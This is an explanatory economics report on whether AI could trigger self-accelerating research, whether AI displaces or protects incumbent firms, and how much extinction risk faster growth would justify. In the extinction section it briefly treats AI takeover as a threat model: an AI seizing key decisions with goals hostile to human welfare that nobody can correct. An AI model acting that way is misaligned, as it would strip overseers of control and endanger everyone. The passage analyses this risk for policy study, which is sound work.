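At r = 1.1, each doubling is faster than the last, and efficiency would mathematically become infinite after about sixteen months, though some physical limit would stop it first. At r = 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over fourteen months. Software can therefore improve very fast for a while even when r is below 1. Even at r = 0.7, Forethought calculates a roughly 30-fold improvement in just under a year if the first doubling takes a month.

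That opening month is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months with people doing the research. It supposes that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. The copies might be inefficient at first. If an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

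### Estimates for software

The six-month figure is a compromise between widely scattered estimates:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training) | 16 months on one estimate, 9 on another |
| Language models (training) | 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 |
| Translation (training) | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go (training) | 4 months |
| Language models (cost of running) | 3.6 months |
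| The video game Dota (training) | 25 days |

Forethought gives most weight to language models and uses a figure between the two estimates for them. The training estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts. The estimate based on running costs is too fast because it includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. This pace is unusual compared with algorithms outside AI. In one survey, almost half of the classes of algorithm had barely improved in decades on problems with very large datasets, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average.

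Estimating r requires dividing the rate of progress by the growth of research effort, as with chips, because fast progress might have taken a huge expansion in research. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides the median improvement of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent, the approximate growth of American programming jobs and computer-science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which Forethought treats with particular caution. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, made more careful estimates for particular fields.

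| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

These figures measure efficiency, meaning how little compute software needs to do something it could already do. Forethought argues that they leave out two sources of progress, each of which might double r. One is that separate improvements multiply, as when a better training method is combined with a better way of running the trained model. The other is that software gains new abilities. Allowing for both, Forethought estimates that r is between 1 and 4.

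It then reduces the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a time when researchers had more chips every year. Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments and get 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, according to Forethought. Which side of the threshold these figures fall on depends on judgement, because nobody has measured the adjustments for the shortage of chips or for new abilities. Halving the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 for the shortage of chips gives 0.7, and then doubling it for new abilities returns it to 1.4.

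The growth in chips is the harder problem because it obscures how much the researchers contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of researchers doubles, the computing power for their experiments rises 16-fold, and software efficiency doubles one and a half times. If the researchers caused all of the improvement, r is 1.5. But if people and computing power contribute equally (with σ = 1), total research effort has doubled two and a half times, and r is only 0.6. Even the 0.6 figure assumes that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs as fast as it multiplies AI researchers. If experiments needed as much computing power as before, r would be 0.3. The same history is therefore consistent with both an explosion and progress that fades quickly.

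A growing stock of chips may also have kept making new, easy discoveries possible. Some algorithms work only at a certain scale, so each new generation of hardware let researchers test ideas that they couldn't have tested before. If the hardware were fixed, they would have to keep searching among the same ideas, and returns might diminish faster than in the past.

Another possible delay comes from training, which can take months for the largest models. Forethought replies that AI companies could use part of any efficiency gain to train faster. If a training run took two months and software became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in twenty days. This would slow an explosion without preventing it, provided that training times kept falling. But each generation would improve by less than it could have, which matters because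 the gains from one generation are supposed to produce the next.

Even an r well above 1 would eventually fall to 0, because further research gains nothing at the physical limit of what the chips can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to lie just above human ability. It adds that r is more likely to be above 1 if AI takes over research soon, before people have made many of the remaining discoveries.

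### AI's share of AI research in 2026

The test describes a world in which AI does all of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development.

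OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the work and choose what to research. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

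Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report an independent test with less flattering results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can handle the technical work and still fall short on the judgement that makes it worth doing.

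AI could go from doing almost none of a company's research to doing a quarter of it in six months without a clear jump in the pace of progress, largely because the tasks left to people are weak links that limit the overall pace. If AI did 26 per cent of the necessary work instantly and for free, and people spent all of their time on the remaining 74 per cent, they would finish 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. Other bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues discuss in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, such as a shortage of chips, would reduce the gain further, as would the time people spend supervising AI.

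AI's share can also rise without saving any human work. If a laboratory where people lead 100 projects adds 35 small AI-led projects that nobody would have bothered with before, AI leads 26 per cent of the total. People still do all the work they did before, and progress is faster only by what the small projects contribute.

A one-off jump in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because diminishing returns then offset part of the gain. A lasting acceleration requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

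AI might make some research less productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model research in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people combine the results into new ideas. This saves people time, but AI also filters out details that would have been useful later. More efficient AI helps discovery when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow it in between. The paper is theoretical and provides no evidence that this effect has occurred, but it gives a reason to measure discoveries as well as automated work.

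Forethought recommends that AI companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. A record of how long each doubling of efficiency took would come much closer to testing r than the share of work that AI leads. The outsiders would also need to know how many researchers and chips each company used, because doubling times can shrink just because a company buys more chips. If doubling times kept shrinking after the outsiders adjusted for both, r would probably be above 1.

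## Is AI displacing incumbent firms or protecting them?

AI could make new ideas much easier to find and still add little to growth, if firms with better ideas can't take business from incumbents. AI gives small new firms skills they would once have had to hire, but it may be even more useful to companies that already have data, computers and customers. Economists have had similar arguments about competition in general and about the internet.

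### Competition and the incentive to innovate

In the basic Aghion-Howitt model, only outsiders innovate, so any competition that cuts the winner's profit discourages research. But studies in the 1990s found more innovation where competition was stronger. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explained the conflict by letting incumbents innovate too. Their incentive to innovate depends on how much an innovation would raise their profit.

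Suppose two firms with equally good products each earn $8 million a year because they avoid undercutting each other, and either would earn $20 million if it pulled ahead. Innovating is then worth an extra $12 million a year. If a price war cuts each firm's current profit to $1 million, innovating is worth an extra $19 million, so competition gives both firms more reason to innovate. It has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up would bring that firm $8 million a year without the price war but only $1 million with it, so competition gives it less reason to innovate.

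In the model, each of two level firms innovates at a rate i₀ and a laggard at a rate i₁:

i₀ = √(m² + 2Δπ) − m

i₁ = √(m² + i₀² + 2π) − m − i₀

π is a leader's profit, and m is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying alone. Δ measures competition and equals 1 minus the fraction of a leader's profit that each level firm can earn. Leaders do no research, because the model assumes that if a leader innovated, the laggard would immediately copy its previous technology. The next table uses innovations that improve efficiency by 20 per cent, an m of 0.15 and an interest rate of zero.

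| Level firm's profit as a share of a leader's | Innovations a year by each level firm | Innovations a year by a laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Total steps forward a year, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (weakest competition) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 40% | 0.453 |
| 33% | 0.34 | 0.19 | 33% | 0.459 |
| 0% (strongest competition) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.448 |

Total innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. Firms spend more of their time level with each other when competition is weak, and extra competition then encourages them to innovate. Under strong competition, one firm is usually behind, and extra competition discourages it from innovating.

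Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of stronger competition. To separate cause from effect, they used changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and action against monopolies. Their fitted curve peaks where profit, after the cost of capital, is about 5 per cent of sales. It implies 36 per cent fewer patents than at the peak when the margin is 10 per cent, and 44 per cent fewer when it is zero.

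The theory explains why the curve is hump-shaped better than it explains how steep the curve is. With no discounting of future profits, total innovation in the model never falls more than about 10 per cent below its peak, for any parameter values that produce a hump. The curve in the British data is much steeper, so something else probably contributes to it.

AI could change an industry's position on this curve. If it helps laggards copy, firms will be level with each other more often, and the curve will peak at a higher level of competition. If it helps leaders pull further ahead, more rivals may give up.

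### The digital wave

Productivity growth in American manufacturing, trade and services rose from 0.8 per cent a year in 1988–1995 to 2.1 per cent in 1996–2005, then fell to 0.4 per cent in 2006–2019. *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) attributes both changes to the expansion of the most efficient companies. Companies such as Walmart and Amazon have efficient ways of working that rivals find hard to copy. They expanded into new markets because either managing many product lines became cheaper or their efficiency lead widened. Productivity rose as they replaced less efficient firms, but later innovators were more likely to face an efficient incumbent.

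An example shows why this discourages research. Suppose that each innovation makes a product 25 per cent better and that efficient firms produce 10 per cent more per worker. An ordinary firm that innovates keeps 20 per cent of its sales as profit if it displaces another ordinary firm, but only 12 per cent if it displaces an efficient one, which can charge less. An efficient innovator's margin also falls, from 27 to 20 per cent, if the firm it displaces is efficient rather than ordinary. The economy's average margin can still rise, because efficient firms have higher margins and now make a larger share of sales.

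In the calibrated model, cheaper management of product lines explains 0.31 of the 1.31 percentage points by which growth accelerated, and 0.56 of the 1.74 points by which it then slowed. A wider efficiency lead explains 0.32 and 0.95 points. Either change alone therefore leaves about three quarters of the burst unexplained. In both cases, people are worse off over the whole period because the slowdown outweighs the burst. The loss is equivalent to about 0.1 per cent of consumption with cheaper management and 3.3 per cent with a wider efficiency lead.

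Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates instead emphasise slower diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to lagging ones. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, they started a model from the economy of 1980 and changed taxes, research subsidies, entry costs and diffusion. Slower diffusion explained at least half of the trends they considered, while the other factors rarely explained more than a tenth. These trends include a falling rate of entry by new firms and a rise in profits from about 6 to 12 per cent of GDP. One possible cause of slower diffusion is that large companies hold more patents. The biggest 1 per cent of firms produced 35 per cent of patents in 1980 and 60 per cent in the 2010s. They also buy many patents from smaller firms, sometimes only to shelve them.

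Entry had been falling since 1980, so the internet can't have started the decline. Researchers also disagree about whether leading firms are to blame. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) that a widening productivity gap and the resulting market power can both be beneficial. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues agree that efficient firms raise productivity when they expand, but disagree about what happens to innovation afterwards. Égert (2026), in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon*, sides with those who blame weaker creative destruction and slower diffusion for the slowdown across rich countries.

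The two explanations of the digital wave suggest different effects for AI. If slow diffusion was the main problem, AI could reverse it by helping firms understand and copy the leaders' methods. If the problem was that a few efficient companies spread into more markets, AI could repeat that pattern by making large companies easier to manage.

### Cheaper entry and stronger incumbents

Both effects can affect the same decision to start a firm. Suppose launching a product costs $400,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of creating a $5 million business. The expected value is $500,000, so a founder goes ahead. If AI does half the work, the cost falls to $200,000 and many weaker ideas become worth trying. But if an incumbent's data and existing customers cut the chance of success to one in thirty, the expected value falls to $167,000, and the founder stays out despite the lower cost.

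Norbäck and Persson (2023), in *Why generative AI can make creative destruction more creative but less destructive*, model a market in which machine learning is more useful to incumbents because they have records of their past operations. This advantage makes entry harder and reduces business stealing, but it also pushes the founders who do enter towards riskier and more creative ideas.

To see why, suppose a founder can choose a safe project, with a 60 per cent chance of making a product 10 per cent better, or a bold one, with a 20 per cent chance of making it 25 per cent better. If profit is proportional to the founder's lead over the incumbent, the safe project has an expected value of 6 and the bold one 5. If the incumbent then uses its data to improve its own product by 5 per cent, the safe project is worth 3 and the bold one 4, so the founder switches to the bold one.

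Norbäck and Persson conclude that making incumbents' data available to everyone may be a mistake, and that helping entrepreneurs get access to machine learning might be better. This conclusion holds only if bold ideas have large benefits for other people. In the example, when the founder switches to a bold idea, the average improvement over the original product falls from 6 to 5 per cent, and fewer founders enter because the reward is lower. Sharing the data would therefore raise growth unless later inventors learned much more from bold discoveries than from safe ones.

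### New firms since ChatGPT

The best evidence on entry comes from *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026). They used conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure which tasks people already do with generative AI, and from this calculated each American industry's exposure. They then compared industries with above-median exposure with the rest, before and after popular AI tools arrived in late 2022.

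In a commercial directory of firms covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms rose by over 20 per cent more in exposed industries. Official data on business applications show a difference of only 3.8 per cent, or 5.5 per cent for corporations. The official data may hide differences between narrower industries because they divide the economy into only about 20 sectors, but they are still a reason not to rely on the 20 per cent figure alone. Both results compare groups of industries, so the difference would grow without any rise in total entry if AI start-ups attracted people who would otherwise have opened restaurants.

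The extra entrants are small. The number of new firms above their industry's usual starting size did not change, and in a separate database of mostly technology start-ups, exposed firms started with about 25 per cent fewer employees. But in exposed industries, employment in firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 per cent and pay by about 5 per cent. If there were 20 per cent more new firms with 25 per cent fewer workers each, employment would have fallen by 10 per cent, so the 25 per cent estimate probably does not apply to new firms in general.

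Employment at older firms in the same industries did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against displacement so far, although Bena and colleagues attribute the lack of change to slow adoption of AI. A firm can also lose sales and profit well before it cuts staff. Founders were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones, so job losses at incumbents do not appear to have caused the increase in entry.

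Small firms also account for most of the new entry in China. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used records of all firms registered there between 2021 and 2024 and found that entry rose most in places that already had people with AI skills. They suggest that generative AI may reduce concentration. Registrations cannot establish this, because even a large number of new firms would barely affect an industry's largest companies if the new firms had few customers.

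Studies of listed companies give a more favourable picture of incumbents. Bena and colleagues cite work by Babina and others in which companies that employed more AI specialists grew faster and innovated more. They also cite evidence that companies exposed to generative AI had unusually high stock returns after ChatGPT's release, because investors expected AI to replace some of their labour. More firms can enter while incumbents grow stronger if most of the new firms serve small markets that large companies ignore.

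### Measuring displacement itself

Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, try to measure how exposed each firm is to other firms' inventions. They use language models to summarise the technologies in American companies' annual reports, then compare the summaries with other firms' recent patents, giving more weight to valuable patents. A company scores highly if other firms have recently patented valuable inventions close to the technologies it sells or uses.

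Between 1997 and 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in this score went with a decline in profit growth of about 11 per cent after one year and 29 per cent after five. Sales, employment and capital investment were also weaker. Industries with higher scores had a wider gap between their fastest-growing and slowest-growing firms, but they did not have faster productivity growth.

This fits poorly with the Aghion-Howitt model, in which more displacement means more growth if innovations stay the same size. Some of the benefit may go to other industries, which a comparison between industries would miss. The measure also excludes unpatented inventions and those by unlisted firms, so it would miss many AI start-ups. The data all predate ChatGPT, but economists could apply Kakhbod and colleagues' method to the years since.

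### Turnover among AI developers

AI developers seem to face much faster creative destruction than other firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the top-ranked model at some point, and open models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. In the basic creative-destruction model, a firm that loses the lead loses its profit for good. But AI developers often regain the lead with their next model, which greatly changes the value of the lead.

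Suppose that the leading developer earns $100 million a year before research costs, that the lead changes about once a year and that investors require a return of 5 per cent. If an overtaken developer never leads again, the leader's position is worth $95 million. If the same three developers take turns, it is worth about $700 million, because each expects to lead again two changes after being overtaken. New models replace old ones equally fast in both cases, but only in the first does an overtaken developer lose its profits permanently. If each developer must spend $20 million a year on research to keep competing, the $700 million falls to $300 million, and at $35 million a year it falls to zero.

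Open models limit what the leader can charge, even if those models never take the lead. If models become 20 per cent more valuable to customers each year and open models are six months behind, the leader can charge about 10 per cent more than the cost of running an open model. With a two-year lag, it could charge 44 per cent more. A short lag therefore keeps the leader's profit margin low, but the leader can keep earning that margin for as long as it keeps improving its model.

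Profits may also move to other parts of the industry. Open and closed models both need chips, so a company that sells chips or rents out computing power can gain whichever developer wins. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how links between chips, cloud services, models and software reinforce concentration. A better model alone is not enough to displace a company with its own cloud business, because that company can reserve scarce chips, spread its costs over many services, attract developers with free computing power and add its model to software customers already use.

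Most new AI firms depend on these suppliers. Bena and colleagues estimate that only 1.3 per cent of start-ups selling AI-based products build core models or the infrastructure for them. About 44 per cent rely heavily on other companies' models, another 51 per cent combine such models with substantial technology of their own, and only 5 per cent depend little on them. In public evidence about the AI tools that start-ups use, mostly company blogs and job advertisements, OpenAI's products account for 49 per cent of mentions and Anthropic's for 22 per cent, though mentions do not measure payments. Still, a start-up that displaces an established accounting firm, for example, may pass much of its revenue to a model developer, which could raise its prices or launch a competing service.

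### Competition policy and the cost of research

In a discussion at the Stockholm School of Economics in December 2025, Aghion called AI "a fantastic source of growth" but warned that control by a few companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would discourage entry and turn AI into a barrier to growth. He wants competition policy to adapt to AI, but not just through stricter enforcement, since he also criticised Europe for a dogmatic approach to competition that ruled out industrial policy.

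His argument is strongest where a firm earns its profit whether or not it innovates. If control of customers' data lets a firm earn $8 million a year with its present product and $10 million with a better one, innovating adds only $2 million a year. A rule that lets customers take their data elsewhere might cut these profits to $1 million and $7 million. The firm would earn less either way, but innovating would add $6 million a year, three times as much as before.

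The strongest reply is that large profits fund expensive research. A developer must pay to train a model before selling it. If training costs $5 billion and the model leads for one year, the developer needs $10 billion of revenue to recover that cost at a 50 per cent margin on sales, but $50 billion at a 10 per cent margin. Policies that lower prices could therefore leave fewer companies able to develop leading models. The prospect of profit also attracts newcomers, and in the example above the rule reduces a newcomer's potential earnings on the better product from $10 million to $7 million.

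Developers don't have to fund research from current profits, though. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, more than eight times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Those investors presumably expect large profits later, so their money does more to ease concerns about how developers will fund research than about whether the research will be profitable enough.

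Some policies would protect entry without directly limiting what a successful innovator can earn. Regulators could stop large firms from buying patents just to shelve them. Bena and colleagues recommend ensuring that small firms have reliable access to the leading models. This would help firms that use AI, but if regulators also set a low price for access, it could reduce the reward for developing AI.

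### Data that would reveal displacement

Data that track customers and profits over several years are more useful for judging whether AI is displacing incumbents than a rise in start-ups or a burst of productivity, neither of which is enough to show displacement. In the digital wave, the burst of productivity came as efficient incumbents expanded.

| Measure | If AI displaces incumbents | If AI protects incumbents |
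|---|---|---|
| Sales of firms founded since 2022 | Their share of the market keeps growing as they age | Most stay small, close or sell themselves to larger firms |
| Older firms in exposed industries | More of them shrink or close than in other industries | They survive at least as often as in other industries |
| Largest firms in each industry | Newer firms take their places | The same firms remain and gain market share |
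| Profits of firms whose technology rivals have improved on | They fall faster than they did before 2020 | They fall less than they did before 2020 |
| AI developers that lose the lead | Their customers and profits move to the new leader | They keep most of their customers until their next model |
| Profits from chips and cloud computing | New suppliers take a growing share | The same few suppliers keep most of them |

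A rise in the average profit margin is hard to interpret because it could come from every firm charging more or from customers moving to firms that already had high margins. To tell the difference, economists would have to track margins within each firm. If AI is repeating the pattern of the digital wave, margins within firms should fall while the average rises, and the same efficient companies should keep expanding.

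Exit rates can also be misleading. If AI makes firms cheaper to start, more weak ones will enter and fail, so total exits could rise while every large incumbent remains in place. The figures should separate young firms from old ones and count sales as well as closures. In the data from 1997 to 2019, rivals' inventions affected profit growth more than twice as much after five years as after one, and even start-ups founded in 2023 will not have had five years to affect incumbents until 2028.

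## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

The growth paths compared so far all assume that humanity survives. Many AI researchers worry that AI systems capable of driving very fast growth could also kill everyone. Economists have therefore added a chance of extinction to their models to see how high it could be before faster growth stopped being worth the risk.

### Adding extinction to a growth model

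The model needs a probability of survival. If the chance of extinction is d a year, humanity survives T years with probability

S = e^(−d·T)

At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is 67 per cent.

It also needs a way to compare being alive with being richer. Economists assign each level of yearly consumption c a utility, u(c), which measures how good a year at that level is. They set the utility of being dead to zero and fix the scale from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, converts this into $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life, about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.

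The last ingredient is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The usual function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the curvature of utility. At θ = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable at θ = 1, a quarter as valuable at θ = 2 and an eighth as valuable at θ = 3. The constant ū sets the value of life. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

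As an illustration, suppose that humanity has one choice. It can keep today's consumption for ever, or take a gamble that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise raises consumption permanently. Set today's consumption to 1 and its utility to 6. At θ = 2, ū must then be 7, so even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) · 7 exceeds 6, which means that p must be below 1 in 7. In general, if a year of life is worth v times yearly consumption, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption is

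1 / [1 + (θ − 1) · v]

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for smaller gains too.

| Consumption if humanity survives | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | any risk short of certainty | 14.3% (1 in 7) | 7.7% (1 in 13) |

At θ = 3, doubling consumption justifies about three quarters of the risk that infinite consumption would. Whether AI will make growth explode therefore matters little for the acceptable risk if θ is 2 or more, though it matters a great deal at θ = 1.

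### Growth, longer lives and the acceptable risk

Jones first considers an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but might end the world in any year that people use it. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, using the AI for another year brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption and a gain of 10 per cent, so people should use it. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

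At θ = 1 people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. At θ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, it costs the equivalent of 12 per cent of consumption from the start, so they should never use the AI at any of these values of θ. Jones stresses that he made up both yearly risk figures.

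His other model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10 per cent or consumption becomes infinite at once, and the AI may also halve the death rate. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
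|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would justify less extinction risk here than in the one-off choice, where the thresholds were 1 in 7 and 1 in 13, because people would now get richer even without AI.

Longer lives make a large difference because the ceiling on utility does not limit their value. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. That would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if nobody got richer.

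This result needs more caution than the others. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster, and part of the benefit is extra people. He also compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If ordinary medical research would eventually halve the death rate, or if a delay would make AI safer, the acceptable risk today would be lower. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause, and in the results from its corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

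### Much lower thresholds

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that society should accept far less risk. People in AI use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Growiec and Prettner build it from four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four to one half gives a combined probability of 19 per cent.

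They assume that growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise be a bottleneck. Society therefore can't have the fastest growth without the danger. They compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover with much faster growth after one. With 30 per cent growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45 per cent at θ = 1, 0.28 per cent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent at θ = 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

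The last two figures are tiny mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set utility to zero at subsistence, the level of consumption below which people die. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 2, this makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at Jones's figure for consumption. At θ = 1.5, it is worth about 430 years. If a year of life were instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the limit in the one-off choice would be 1 in 4 at θ = 1.5. Anyone who accepts the values of life that governments use should therefore reject the lowest of these thresholds, even if they agree with Growiec and Prettner about the dangers of a takeover.

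### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

In Jones's models, people are safe from extinction if they leave AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is dangerous if risky technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. To survive indefinitely, it must reduce the yearly risk towards zero.

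In their model, a planner divides potential output between consumption and safety. In the simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of potential output that people consume. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, they consume half of potential output instead of all of it, and the risk halves.

A poor society spends nothing on safety, because it values extra consumption more. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it begins to pay for safety. Risk rises and then falls, but it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is above 1. The curvature that makes people unwilling to gamble for more consumption in Jones's model also makes a rich society willing to pay for safety.

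The simulation sets today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year and θ at 1.5. Risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. In the long run, technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent, because so much of the gain goes to safety. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years.

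That benefit is small, and it requires all technologies to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress in dangerous technology, without faster progress in safety, reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI might create this imbalance if companies improved its abilities faster than anyone learned to control it.

The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than living with it. Suppose the next ten inventions each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90 per cent whether people make them in ten years or a hundred, and only making some of them safer or skipping them would improve it. Jones's one-off risk from AI is of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude, in a 2025 version of their paper, that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above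 zero and may be high, provided some risky technology already exists.

Wealth may not lead to safety if countries fear one another. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous weapons at any level of consumption. The model excludes this motive because it has a single planner with no rivals.

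### Waiting when harm is irreversible

A society unsure whether a technology is dangerous can wait and learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study this choice across many sectors in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They consider harm from misuse in general, which need not mean extinction.

Suppose that an AI system would be worth $10 billion this year and $100 billion over later years, with a 10 per cent chance of also doing $300 billion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now has an expected value of 110 − 0.1 × 300, or $80 billion. If people will know in a year whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 100, or $90 billion, even though they lose the first year's benefits. Waiting is better here because the damage is irreversible. If people could instead withdraw a harmful system after a year, with only $30 billion of damage done, adopting it now would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 100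 − 0.1 × 30, or $97 billion.

In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the example, doubling both the later benefits and the possible damage raises the advantage of waiting a year from $10 billion to $30 billion, because the benefits lost during that year stay the same.

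Firms adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage it causes. A firm that bore a third of the damage would value adopting now at $100 billion, so it would not wait. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best result may come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

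The case for waiting depends on learning about the dangers in the meantime. If people can discover them only by using the technology, a long delay achieves little. Gans (2024) notes that Acemoglu and Lensman also examine regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under supervision. These trials could reveal dangers before everyone is exposed to them, as long as the trials themselves can't cause a catastrophe.

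### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over ten to twenty years, that would be roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

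This is the value of removing the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. Jones's baseline assumes that people care only about their own lives and that the risk is 1 per cent after ten years. Spending on safety can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable part that remains. He calculates that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 per cent. It is at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third.

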